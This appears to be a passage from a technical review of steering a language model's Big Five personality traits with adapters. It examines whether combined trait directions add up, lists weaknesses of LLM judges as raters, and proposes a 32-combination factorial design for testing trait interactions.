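The most direct test of combined traits is *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes*, from the persona-curvature project. The project made ten mixtures of its five axes and scaled each to the length of a single axis. It then added each mixture to the Qwen model at strengths of −2, −1, 1 and 2, where 2 is the length of one adapter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the replies to 24 open-ended prompts without being told which mixture produced them.

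If d is the change in the five scores, the gap between the actual and predicted effects is

‖d(A + B) − (d(A) + d(B))‖ / ‖d(A) + d(B)‖

A gap of 0 is perfect additivity. A gap of 1 means that the error was as large as the predicted effect.

| Mixture | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion + agreeableness | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion + conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
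| Extraversion + stability | 0.53 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Extraversion + intellect | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness + conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.84 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness + stability | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness + stability | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion + agreeableness + intellect | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Extraversion − conscientiousness | 1.46 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
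| Agreeableness − intellect | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The median gap is the 53% mentioned earlier. In points, the median gap is 0.78, about 2.5 times the judge's noise of 0.32. The project concluded that the axes do not add, and that opposing mixtures fail while reinforcing ones combine tolerably well. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds is weak, because only one of the two opposing mixtures clearly fails and a reinforcing mixture has the largest gap in the table.

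That mixture may also have failed for a simpler reason. Adding the conscientiousness axis raised its score by 0.8 points, while subtracting it lowered the score by 3.4. If the project predicted the effect of subtraction by reversing the sign of the effect of addition, it would have predicted far too small a drop even if the two traits did not interfere.

The comparison with noise also makes the departure from additivity look too large. The 0.32 is the error in one set of five scores, but the departure for a pair depends on three sets, one for the mixture and one for each axis. If their errors are independent, noise alone would produce a departure of about 0.32 × √3 = 0.55, so the actual departure is about 1.4 times the noise. Scaling may also inflate the departure. When a mixture of two axes is scaled to the length of one, each axis has only 0.71 of its full strength. If the project's prediction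 used the full separate effects, as its formula suggests, a perfectly additive model would show a departure of 0.29.

Comparing results across strengths is another check. Second-order interference grows faster with strength than the separate effects do, so the gap should grow too. Instead, the median gap fell from 0.60 at strength 1 to 0.51 at strength 2, as expected if much of it was noise. But noise can't explain everything, because subtracting extraversion and agreeableness together at strength 2 gave results roughly 1.5 to 2.2 points away from the prediction. The effects in this model probably do depart from additivity, though by less than the headline figure.

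The set-up had other weaknesses. About 59% of the replies in the project's steering tests stopped mid-sentence at the 512-token limit, according to *Behaviour*. A closing question about the user's feelings, for example, might therefore never reach the judge. When the judge scored some replies twice, the scores correlated at 0.91 for conscientiousness but only 0.76 for extraversion. All the results come from one model with 4 billion parameters.

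#### Why other results look better

In *Persona Cartography*, two adapters added to Llama each kept nearly their full effect on their own trait. Feng and colleagues combined inventive and nervous steering directions and got an even better result, with a gap of about 0.02 on the three scores they reported.

The choice of pairs probably explains part of the difference. The gaps in the Qwen test range from 0.11 to 1.84, so someone who tried only one or two pairs could easily get a favourable result. The criterion matters too, since *Persona Cartography* emphasised the two target traits, while the gap includes errors on all five. Its adapters were also trained for whole traits, while the Qwen axes are averages over adjectives. The shared component probably didn't cause the Qwen result, because subtracting one pole from the other removes it from each axis.

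Traits may also weaken each other while the model writes. *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16*, from the same project, combined an adapter for one trait with a system prompt for another. While the model read the user's message, its activations shifted by nearly the sum of the two separate shifts (0.96 of the adapter's plus 0.92 of the prompt's). While it wrote its reply, the best-fitting shares fell to 0.68 and 0.62. If two adapters behaved the same way, their combined effect would be well below the sum of their separate effects, but both traits might still be recognisable. The project did not have a judge score these replies.

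### Measurement traps

A judge may assume that friendly people are also outgoing. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found a likely source of this assumption. They calculated how 385 traits go together in people's impressions, using millions of ratings of fictional characters, and compared this pattern with the one among trait directions inside a Qwen model. The two patterns correlated at 0.77, and one of the model's two main directions was social warmth. The evidence is indirect because the team studied the model's activations, not its ratings of replies.

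Such a bias is hard to identify from scores alone. The retrained *Persona Cartography* adapter for low extraversion changed the emotional stability score more than the extraversion score. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* suggests that the judge read quiet replies as calm ones. But the adapter's nearest neighbour in weight space was the one for "unexcitable", so the model may really have become calmer. One could test the judge with handwritten replies that are warm but unsociable, such as a kind note encouraging someone to spend the evening alone. If these get high extraversion scores, the judge is biased. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly compares the halo effect in language-model judges with that in trained human raters for essay marking.

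Adding a second model as judge has limited value because the two may disagree, and even when they agree, they may share a bias. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges' scores correlated at 0.82 for extraversion but only 0.50 for agreeableness. Contreras (2026) found signs of a shared bias in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. On a scale for how responsive a model is, the models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies. The judges also appeared to use length as a shortcut when rating verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

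Questionnaires are a poor substitute for reading what a model writes. Across the five scales Contreras developed, models' self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour, compared with 0.51 between human and model judges. The persona-curvature project compared 100 adapters' Big Five Inventory scores with the blind judge's and found correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. According to *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), an adapter's general tendency to agree with items predicted its neuroticism score at 0.72. TRAIT, which uses questions about concrete situations, distinguished the high and low poles of all five traits, so it would be a better second method.

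A model that already scores high on a trait leaves little room to measure an increase. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the high-agreeableness delta raised Llama's already high score by only 0.45 points, while the low-agreeableness delta lowered it by 2.91. Asking the judge which of two replies is more agreeable would avoid this ceiling. But it is easy to blame a ceiling for a missing increase that has another cause. The persona-curvature project did so when its ten adapters for conscientious adjectives produced no average increase in conscientiousness. A single adapter trained on the whole trait later raised the score by 35% of the available room from the same starting point.

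Finally, damaged text can look like a trait. In the table of effects, as in the earlier one for the retrained adapters, conscientiousness falls in every row except the one meant to raise it. Damage may be part of the reason. *Behaviour and interventions* implies that 24 of the project's 72 evenly spread directions made the model repeat itself in a loop on at least one prompt, and a judge could easily read such a reply as careless or unintelligent. The project counts loops as damage before interpreting any trait score. Adding random directions of the same length and subtracting their average effect would be a useful further control.

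### A full design

A better test would build all 32 high and low combinations of the Big Five, with one delta per trait and every coefficient at 0.4, which keeps the total within the limit that Llama tolerates. Let xᵢ be +1 if a model has the high delta for trait i and −1 if it has the low one. For each trait score sⱼ, one fits

sⱼ = μⱼ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢ + Σ γᵢₖⱼxᵢxₖ + error

where the last sum covers each pair of traits once. The coefficient βⱼⱼ is a trait's own effect, βᵢⱼ is the effect of trait i's deltas on trait j, and γᵢₖⱼ is the interaction between traits i and k. That makes 16 terms for each score, which leaves 16 of the 32 models' results to estimate the error.

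The invented extraversion scores below show how this works for two traits. Each number is an average over the eight models with that combination.

| | Low extraversion delta | High extraversion delta |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness delta | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| High agreeableness delta | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Switching from low to high extraversion adds 1.2 points in disagreeable models and 0.8 in agreeable ones. The average is 1.0, and the own effect is half of that, 0.5, because x runs from −1 to +1. The agreeableness deltas have a cross-trait effect of 0.2, and the interaction is −0.1.

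All 32 models contribute to every estimate, so the noise shrinks by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. In the Qwen test, the judge's noise on a 24-reply average was 0.11 to 0.21 points, depending on the trait. With that much noise, each estimate would have a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, although differences between prompts would add to it.

The 32 combinations alone would miss interference from the component the deltas share. Every combination contains that component five times, so the constant μⱼ would absorb its effect. The design therefore also needs each of the ten deltas added alone at 0.4. If the five deltas don't interfere, half the difference in score between trait j's high and low single-delta models should equal βⱼⱼ.

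#### Asking a judge to name the combination

For the blind test, a judge would read each model's replies to ordinary requests, such as planning a trip or commenting on an essay, and label each trait high or low. The prompts should not ask for self-descriptions, because a reply such as "I'm outgoing" would reveal the label directly. A judge guessing at random would label all five traits correctly 1 time in 32. With one attempt per model, four or more fully correct answers would happen by luck about 2% of the time. The standard is demanding, since a judge who labels each trait correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 33% of the time.

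Beating chance would still not prove that the traits are distinct. Suppose the judge can tell only whether a model seems mostly good or mostly bad, and labels all five traits accordingly (with low neuroticism as the good pole). That judge would identify 2 of the 32 combinations correctly, twice the chance rate, and would be right on 69% of the individual traits.

A fairer test would show the judge two models, one extraverted and disagreeable and the other introverted and agreeable, with the other three traits the same, and ask which is which. The judge could rely much less on a general impression, because each model has one attractive trait and one unattractive one. Repeating this for all ten pairs of traits would show which pairs the judge confuses.

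To test whether a judge can also recover the strength of each trait, we need models whose coefficients vary independently, so that one might be strongly extraverted and slightly agreeable. *Persona Cartography* made mixtures with random coefficients to measure accuracy on MMLU. Scoring the traits of those mixtures would provide this test.

Existing studies have done many of the separate parts:

| Part of the design | Closest existing work |
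|---|---|
| Building all 32 combinations | Sun and colleagues, at four strengths |
| Measuring by unlike methods | Sun and colleagues, with interviews and word counts |
| Measuring effects on all five traits | The persona-curvature project, for single axes and ten mixtures |
| Checking agreement across traits and methods | Zhang and colleagues, for prompted personas |
| Identifying a persona from its behaviour | Zhang and colleagues, by matching behaviour to self-descriptions |
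| Naming a combination of deltas blind | Apparently none |
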